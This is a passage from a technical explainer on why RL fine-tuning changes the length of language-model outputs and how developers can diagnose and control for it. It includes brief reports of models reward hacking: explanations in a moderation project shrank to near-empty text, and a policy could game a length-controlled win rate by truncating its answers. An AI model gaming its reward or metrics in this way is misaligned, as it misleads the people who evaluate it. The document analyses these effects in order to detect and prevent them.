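The sources disagree about the size of the effect. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* describes the effect as minor in GRPO, where above-average and below-average answers roughly balance, and larger in GSPO. GSPO's usual clipping limits exclude more below-average answers than above-average ones. The remaining updates therefore come mostly from above-average answers, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them.

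Its experiments support this. With the data, score and settings fixed, a vision-language model wrote longer answers under GRPO and steadily shorter ones under GSPO. Replacing GSPO with LUSPO raised the average length from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a 30-billion-parameter one. Each comparison used the same score for both runs, so the score can't account for the difference in length.

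*R²PO* (2026) also reports a small effect in GRPO. After 100 training steps, wrong answers to school mathematics problems averaged 295 tokens, up from 281 before training, while correct ones stayed at 212. That 5% rise may overstate the change in behaviour, because the problems a model still gets wrong as it improves tend to be harder, and harder problems usually get longer answers.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only*, consider the effect much more important. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. Under GRPO, the model's wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer, while its correct ones lengthened only slightly. A simpler method that trained on both right and wrong answers also lengthened the text, but training on correct answers alone barely changed its length. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*,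 found something similar. When they capped answers at 8,192 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on wrong answers lost 3.9 points on a mathematics competition, and one trained only on correct answers lost 1.3.

Both results suggest that learning from wrong answers lengthens text. Neither shows that the division causes this, because the comparisons changed which answers the model learned from, not how the loss weighted them. LUSPO therefore provides the best-controlled evidence, and in its results the size of the effect depends heavily on the algorithm.

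Dividing by length doesn't always push output length in the same direction either. Removing the division shortened answers in Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiments but lengthened them in LUSPO's. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a vision model to find large numbers of objects in images. Early in training, its short outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, so GRPO's division pushed the model to list fewer objects. The paper therefore adopted Dr. GRPO's constant divisor.

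Longer answers don't always mean a more capable model, although LUSPO's were more accurate and its paper treats growth in length as a sign of greater ability. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with token-level averaging. The model reached 19.5% accuracy on a competition with answers of over 12,000 tokens. Adding a length penalty to the score shortened answers to about 6,600 tokens and raised accuracy to 24.7%. Equal token weights remove one artificial pressure on length, but they don't ensure that answers are the best length.

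### Explanations that shrank from 250 words to 50

A content-moderation project at Meta shows how hard it can be to tell what caused a change in length. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain whether a post broke a policy and then give a true-or-false label. When the reward depended only on the label, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had almost no content.

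Liu, Lu and colleagues call this reward hacking. The reward gave no credit for explanations, but that does not mean it favored shorter ones. If short and long explanations lead to correct labels equally often, the reward is length-independent and the pressure to write less must have come from elsewhere.

One possible cause is the training set-up. The KL coefficient was zero, so nothing kept the model close to its original style. Liu, Lu and colleagues also normalised at the level of whole texts, following GSPO, to reduce length bias, although GSPO made that bias worse in LUSPO's experiments. Alternatively, short explanations may have led to correct labels more often, since a long one has more chances to go wrong. In that case the score did favour short text. The project didn't test these possibilities separately.

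Measured factual errors fell as the explanations shrank, but mainly because the model made fewer statements that could be wrong. The team then added rewards for correct format, for a target length range and for reasoning that another model judged sound. For one model, the length reward raised F1 on the labels from 0.47 to 0.54, and the reasoning reward raised it to 0.60. For another, the length reward left F1 at 0.49, and the reasoning reward raised it to 0.61. The 95% intervals are about 0.15 to 0.2 wide, so the gain from the length reward could be due to chance.

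### Separating the causes

A developer who sees length drift can find the source with a few short runs that share the same model, prompts and maximum length.

One way to test for length pressure from PPO is to give every text a score of −0.5 in one run and +0.5 in another, including texts that the length limit cuts off. This doesn't test GRPO's main loss, because identical scores make every advantage zero and leave only the KL term. Mu and colleagues found that identical scores also occur often in ordinary training. In two common reasoning datasets, more than half the problems had eight answers that were all right or all wrong.

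One way to test whether the training algorithm itself changes length is to score each text 1 or 0 at random, with 1 as frequent as high scores are in the real task. Length may drift in either direction in a single run, so only a drift that repeats across several runs is meaningful. Random scores can also change what a model does. Samineni and colleagues cite work in which such scores improved the performance of Qwen models.

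Another test restores the real score and compares two ways of averaging, with one run dividing by length and the other by a constant. Setting the constant close to the average length at the start keeps the updates similar in size, so the comparison doesn't also change the speed of learning.

| Run | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Constant score, PPO | Longer at −0.5, shorter at +0.5 | Division by length, or λ below 1 with an inaccurate value network |
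| Constant score, PPO or GRPO | Shorter whatever the constant, but steady at β = 0 | KL penalty |
| Random score, GRPO | Same drift in several runs | Uneven clipping, or the KL penalty if β is above 0 |
| Real score, two kinds of averaging | Drift only with division by length | Division by length |
| Real score, two kinds of averaging | Similar drift in both | The score, if the constant-score and random-score runs were steady |

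If the first result appears, repeating the run with a constant divisor and then with λ = 1 shows which of the two causes matters more.

A steady length under random scores doesn't rule out GRPO's division by response length as a cause of longer outputs. Random scores give the policy no way to tell a failing attempt from a promising one, so it can't learn to prolong the failures. Only the comparison with the real score tests for this.

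Several causes can also act together or cancel out. A KL penalty that shortens text may hide the effect of a score that lengthens it, and lowering β would then make length jump although the score hasn't changed. The real-score runs are therefore worth repeating at β = 0, at least briefly. If length still drifts in those runs with a constant divisor, and the constant-score and random-score runs were steady, the drift comes from a relationship between score and length among the policy's own texts. The feature tests described earlier can then show which part of the score causes it.

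## Telling better text from longer or shorter text

Suppose training has lengthened the bread explanations from 100 words to 180, and readers prefer the new ones. Even a developer who knows why the length changed can't yet tell whether the writing improved. The extra 80 words may explain what gluten does or just restate the opening. Comparing only texts of equal length removes both the advantage of padding and the credit for explaining gluten.

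### When length is part of quality

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested language models as exam markers. Six model configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, and the same six marked all the answers, using the official answers and marking criteria where these existed. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74 for every marker, which looks like a strong preference for length.

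Across models, however, longer answers did not score higher. The six answer sheets came from two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers averaged about 230 characters, with a mean score of 0.875, while Claude Sonnet 5's averaged about 520 characters, with a mean score of 0.868. At the highest effort, Luna's sheet outscored Sonnet's by 0.055 with less than half the text. Lin concludes that length is a proxy for completeness. Within a question, the longer answer tends to cover more of what the markers want, but a wordier style doesn't in itself make a model's answers more complete.

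That is plausible, but two models are too few to separate the effect of length from that of their other differences. The averages could also come out equal if Sonnet's answers were less complete and the judges rewarded length. Long essays may add to the problem by raising a sheet's average length without changing its score, since judges gave all six writers' essays nearly the same mark.

People voting on a website have no marking criteria, and there the evidence is harder to read. Zilinskas and colleagues modelled the votes on the French site Compar:IA like this:

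P(A wins) = σ( β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f · Δ_f )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a probability, β is the strength of each model, Δ_f is the difference between the two answers on feature f in standard deviations, and γ_f is that feature's weight. With formatting features alone, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning. Adding length and language features reduced this to 11.0%, so part of the apparent effect of bold text came from features that tend to accompany it. Length itself was associated with 8.3% higher odds overall, 44.6% among shorter answers and only 6.3% among longer ones, as expected if an answer needs some room to cover the question and gains little after that.

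The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and gpt-oss-120b fell 48. But the new ranking was no closer to independent measures of ability. It correlated at 0.635 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 0.717 for the raw ranking, and the difference could be due to chance. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that controlling for length can remove credit for real completeness along with bias, and they recommend publishing both rankings. Developers should likewise report both the raw and the length-controlled gains from a training run.

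How much length should count also depends on the question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built this into a reward model called ALBM:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + g(x) · l(x, y)

Like ODIN, ALBM has separate heads for quality (q) and length (l), but it includes both in the reward. The weight g depends only on the prompt, so length can count for a lot in a request for a full explanation and for little in a request for a fact. Bu and colleagues trained each kind of reward model on WebGPT and then ran PPO on a model whose answers averaged 198 tokens. In the table, GPT-4o compares each policy with the one trained on the ordinary reward model.

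| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people preferred the longer answer | Errors when they preferred the shorter | Length after PPO | Win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19% | 64% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44% | 37% | 125 | 25 / 30 / 45 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45% | 39% | 206 | 28 / 41 / 31 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30% | 47% | 228 | 37 / 35 / 28 |

Suppressing length on every prompt made the reward models less accurate, and the two policies trained on them lost more comparisons than they won. ALBM's policy won more than it lost, with answers 13% shorter than the ordinary policy's. If GPT-4o is biased towards long answers, the bias worked against all three policies, so ALBM's result is more convincing and the other two policies' losses may be overstated.

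The error columns are weaker evidence than they seem, because Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" whenever the longer answer won, whether or not the prompt called for detail. Any reward model that gives length less weight will tend to make more errors on those pairs and fewer on the rest. ALBM's lead in accuracy over the ordinary model also disappeared with two other base models, where it was 0.3 and 1.2 points behind, though it still beat both uniform corrections. There is a good case for letting length count on some prompts, but nobody has a reliable way to identify those prompts.

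### Comparing texts of equal length

The simplest control is to throw out comparisons between texts of very different lengths. Singhal and colleagues' length bands do this for scores. *SERL* (2025) does it for pairwise judgements, inside the training reward itself. A comparison counts only if

1 − α < (winner's length) / (loser's length) < 1 + α

With α = 0.25, a 100-word winner gets credit for beating texts of 80 to 133 words. SERL also multiplies each win by the loser's length divided by the winner's, so a shorter winner earns more.

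*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) applied a similar rule to published-style rankings, keeping only the prompts on which a model's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length. Before matching, all three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. On the matched prompts, two of the judges preferred Opus, so length can explain the original ranking. It can't explain why Qwen3-Next-80B beat the larger Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer answers, but it won with every judge both before and after matching.

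Matching responses by length discards data, and the prompts that remain may be unusual. If a trained policy nearly always writes longer responses than the old one, the few matched pairs may come mostly from questions with one-line answers.

A *length-controlled win rate* uses all the pairs. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed it for a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. They fit this formula to the judge's choices:

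P(model beats baseline) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ · d )

θ is the model's advantage over the baseline, ΔL is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and d is how hard the instruction is for the baseline. The tanh function levels off, so going from 500 extra words to 600 matters less than going from 0 to 100. Setting ΔL to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the win rate the model would have at the baseline's length:

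length-controlled win rate = 100 · average of σ( θ + ψ · d )

Dubois and colleagues tested the length control by asking the same GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful. Across 38 models, the control raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

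Later work found weaknesses in this estimate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that it needs both long and short answers from each model, which AlpacaEval doesn't check for. If every answer is longer than the baseline's, the win rate at equal length is entirely extrapolated. The paper suggests prompting the model for shorter or longer answers to get the missing lengths. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length it asked for. The method also needs about 400 items per comparison, according to *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026).

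The controlled win rate would also make a bad reward, because a policy trained on it could learn to exploit it by truncating answers. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for strong answers that were already close to the baseline's length. The resulting set had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a controlled win rate of 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Penalizing large values of φ lowered the controlled win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

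### A gain that shrinks at equal length

This example uses invented figures. Each of 400 prompts has two texts, the first from the policy before training and the second from the policy after it. An outside judge picks the better text in each pair. To keep the arithmetic simple, the second text is always 100 words longer than the first, the same length, or 100 words shorter.

| New text | Pairs | Wins for the new text |
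|---|---|---|
| 100 words longer | 280 | 196 (70%) |
| Same length | 100 | 53 (53%) |
| 100 words shorter | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| **All** | **400** | **256 (64%)** |

The raw win rate is 64%, but at equal length it is 53%. With only 100 pairs, the 95% interval for the equal-length rate runs from about 43% to 63%, so there may be no gain.

For the regression, the standard deviation of the length differences is 57 words. Leaving out the difficulty term, the best fit is close to

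P(new text wins) = σ( 0.12 + 0.78 · tanh(ΔL / 57) )

This gives 70%, 53% and 35% for the three groups, so the length-controlled win rate is 53%. It agrees with the matched pairs because the invented numbers follow the curve, which real data might not do.

Neither method explains the other 11 points. The judge may prefer long texts, or the longer texts may contain more. One way to find out is to cut every sentence that adds no fact, step or example from the 280 longer texts, then have the judge compare them with the old texts again. If they still win about 70% of the time, the extra wins came from content, but if they win only about 53%, the wins came mostly from padding. Someone has to check that the editing didn't remove content, which takes a lot of work, but even a sample of 100 texts would be informative. Zilinskas and colleagues call for the same kind of experiment on formatting, with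 the content held fixed.

### Controlling a score instead of a win rate

A developer who has scores and not pairwise judgements can use the regression from Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*:

1. For each prompt, sample texts from the reference policy. Record the mean and standard deviation of their scores (μᵣ and σᵣ) and of their lengths (μ_L and σ_L).
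2. Take the trained policy's texts and express each score and length as a number of standard deviations from the mean for its prompt.
3. Fit a straight line through all of these points. Its slope k is the rise in score per unit of length.
4. Subtract the part of each score that the line attributes to length:

r_LC = r − k · σᵣ · (L − μ_L) / σ_L

If k is 0.3 and σᵣ is 0.02, a text two standard deviations longer than usual for its prompt loses 0.012.

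Matrenok and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with four methods that learn from stored texts, without PPO. Subtracting the starting model's score from theirs gives these gains:

| Method | Raw gain | Length-controlled gain |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0424 | 0.0386 |
| REBEL | 0.0418 | 0.0371 |
| SimPO | 0.0457 | 0.0457 |
| QRPO | 0.0453 | 0.0487 |

Controlling for length reduced DPO's gain by 9% and REBEL's by 11%, left SimPO's unchanged, and increased QRPO's by 8%. SimPO was very slightly ahead on the raw score, while QRPO was clearly ahead on the length-controlled score. Most of the gain remained in every case, so length explains little of it here.

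Like Huang and colleagues' fitted curve, the line doesn't separate a bias from a deserved advantage. It is also only roughly accurate when training has moved most texts far outside their earlier range of lengths.

With several training runs to choose from, it is possible to match whole policies. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, compare each length-controlled run with a run trained on quality alone:

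gain retained = (S − S_start) / (S_quality − S_start)

compression = 1 − L / L_quality

Weng and colleagues tested three ways of controlling length on a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. Compared with training on quality alone, all three cut average length by 32% to 33%. Two kept about 75% of the quality-only run's gain in average benchmark score, and the third kept 102%. The third method gives shorter answers a bonus only when their quality already earns them a positive advantage, so a bad answer can't benefit from being short. Its result suggests that about a third of the quality-only run's length was unnecessary for these benchmarks. However, the measured length includes hidden reasoning as well as the answer, so the finished text may have shrunk by much less.

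### A routine for a training run

Before the run starts, set aside at least 400 prompts that training never uses. Half can serve for choosing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) and the other half for reporting the result. Then, at each checkpoint, generate fresh texts and plot:

- the mean length, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the share of texts cut off by the length limit
- the total score and every feature in it
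- the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt
- an outside judge's win rate against the starting policy, both raw and at equal length
- repetition, including restated answers, which gave away the collapse in Li and colleagues' longest run

Matrenok and colleagues saved five evenly spaced checkpoints per run and evaluated each three times. Five checkpoints are reasonable for the more demanding measurements but too few for length, which can collapse within 100 steps. Length is trivial to record, so it is worth plotting at every step.

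The feature tests also need repeating. Matrenok and colleagues used ArmoRM, a reward model whose developers had reduced its length bias on one dataset. The bias came back when the model scored chats unlike that dataset. A sensible rule is to repeat the cutting, joining and plotting tests on new output at every checkpoint, and whenever mean length has changed by 10% since the last test. The 10% is a guess, but some fixed trigger is better than waiting until something looks wrong.

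Training needs an outside judge because the reward can't be used to check itself. PARED's frozen reward, for instance, ended up scoring the policy's answers above the demonstrations the reward had learned from. The judge should come from a different model family and play no part in training. Once a developer uses it to pick checkpoints, it is no longer fully independent, so a second judge should score only the final candidates.

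At least one check should measure something other than a judge's preference. When Weng and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash on quality alone, its judged score rose from 28.3 to 60.2 on hard prompts and from 47.5 to 80.6 on creative writing. But its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 53.0 to 40.1. Anyone looking only at the judged scores would have missed this decline. For the bread explanations, the held-back check could be a list of facts that a good explanation gets right, together with the checks on confidence and agreement described earlier.

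Lin's experiments suggest that a judge for questions with known answers should be given the official answer. Removing the detailed marking criteria changed almost nothing as long as the judge still had that answer. Removing the answer too lowered agreement between judges from 0.888 to 0.628, where 1 means they are interchangeable, and raised marks by 0.074. The judge should also pass two easy tests that Lin used, giving zero to an empty text and nearly full marks to the official answer. Lin's judges passed both but still couldn't separate the essays, so passing doesn't show that a judge can rank prose. Judging style still requires people to compare a sample.

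One run of a judge isn't enough either. Ayyagari looked at 15 expected orderings between pairs of models. Twelve held in all ten runs of one judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge. The paper recommends at least five runs, judges from two families and a *paired bootstrap*. In a paired bootstrap, you draw prompts at random with replacement many times, keep both policies' results for each prompt together, and count how often the same policy comes out ahead.

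It is best to set the stopping rule before the run, when promising results can't yet influence it. A reasonable rule is to stop when the score has risen over two successive checkpoints but the outside judge's win rate at equal length has not, and to return to the checkpoint before those two. If the raw win rate is still rising, the editing test should be run before stopping, because the policy may be writing more complete texts. A falling fact-check score, or a growing share of texts that hit the length limit, is enough reason to pause immediately.

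From the remaining checkpoints, Matrenok and colleagues first shortlist those whose raw scores are statistically close to the best, then narrow the list by length-controlled score. This order seems sensible because it prevents a policy from being chosen only because of the length correction.

### When the user sets the length

Much of this difficulty comes from not knowing how long the text should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests leave this undefined, and that evaluation prompts should state a length. If a user asks for 50 words on why bread rises, a 200-word text fails, even if it is otherwise good.

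For such tasks, each test prompt should state a length range, and the developer should report both the share of texts within that range and the quality of those texts compared with others written to the same request. A single combined score could hide a policy that exceeds the limit but offsets the penalty with extra content. Some ranges should be much shorter or much longer than the policy's usual output, since a policy may meet a 150-word limit only because it always writes 140 words.

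A length-controlled win rate is unsuitable when the prompt requests a specific length, because it estimates how the policy would do at the baseline's length. If the prompt requests 50 words and the baseline's answer has 200, the metric estimates how the policy would do at 200 words instead of the requested 50.
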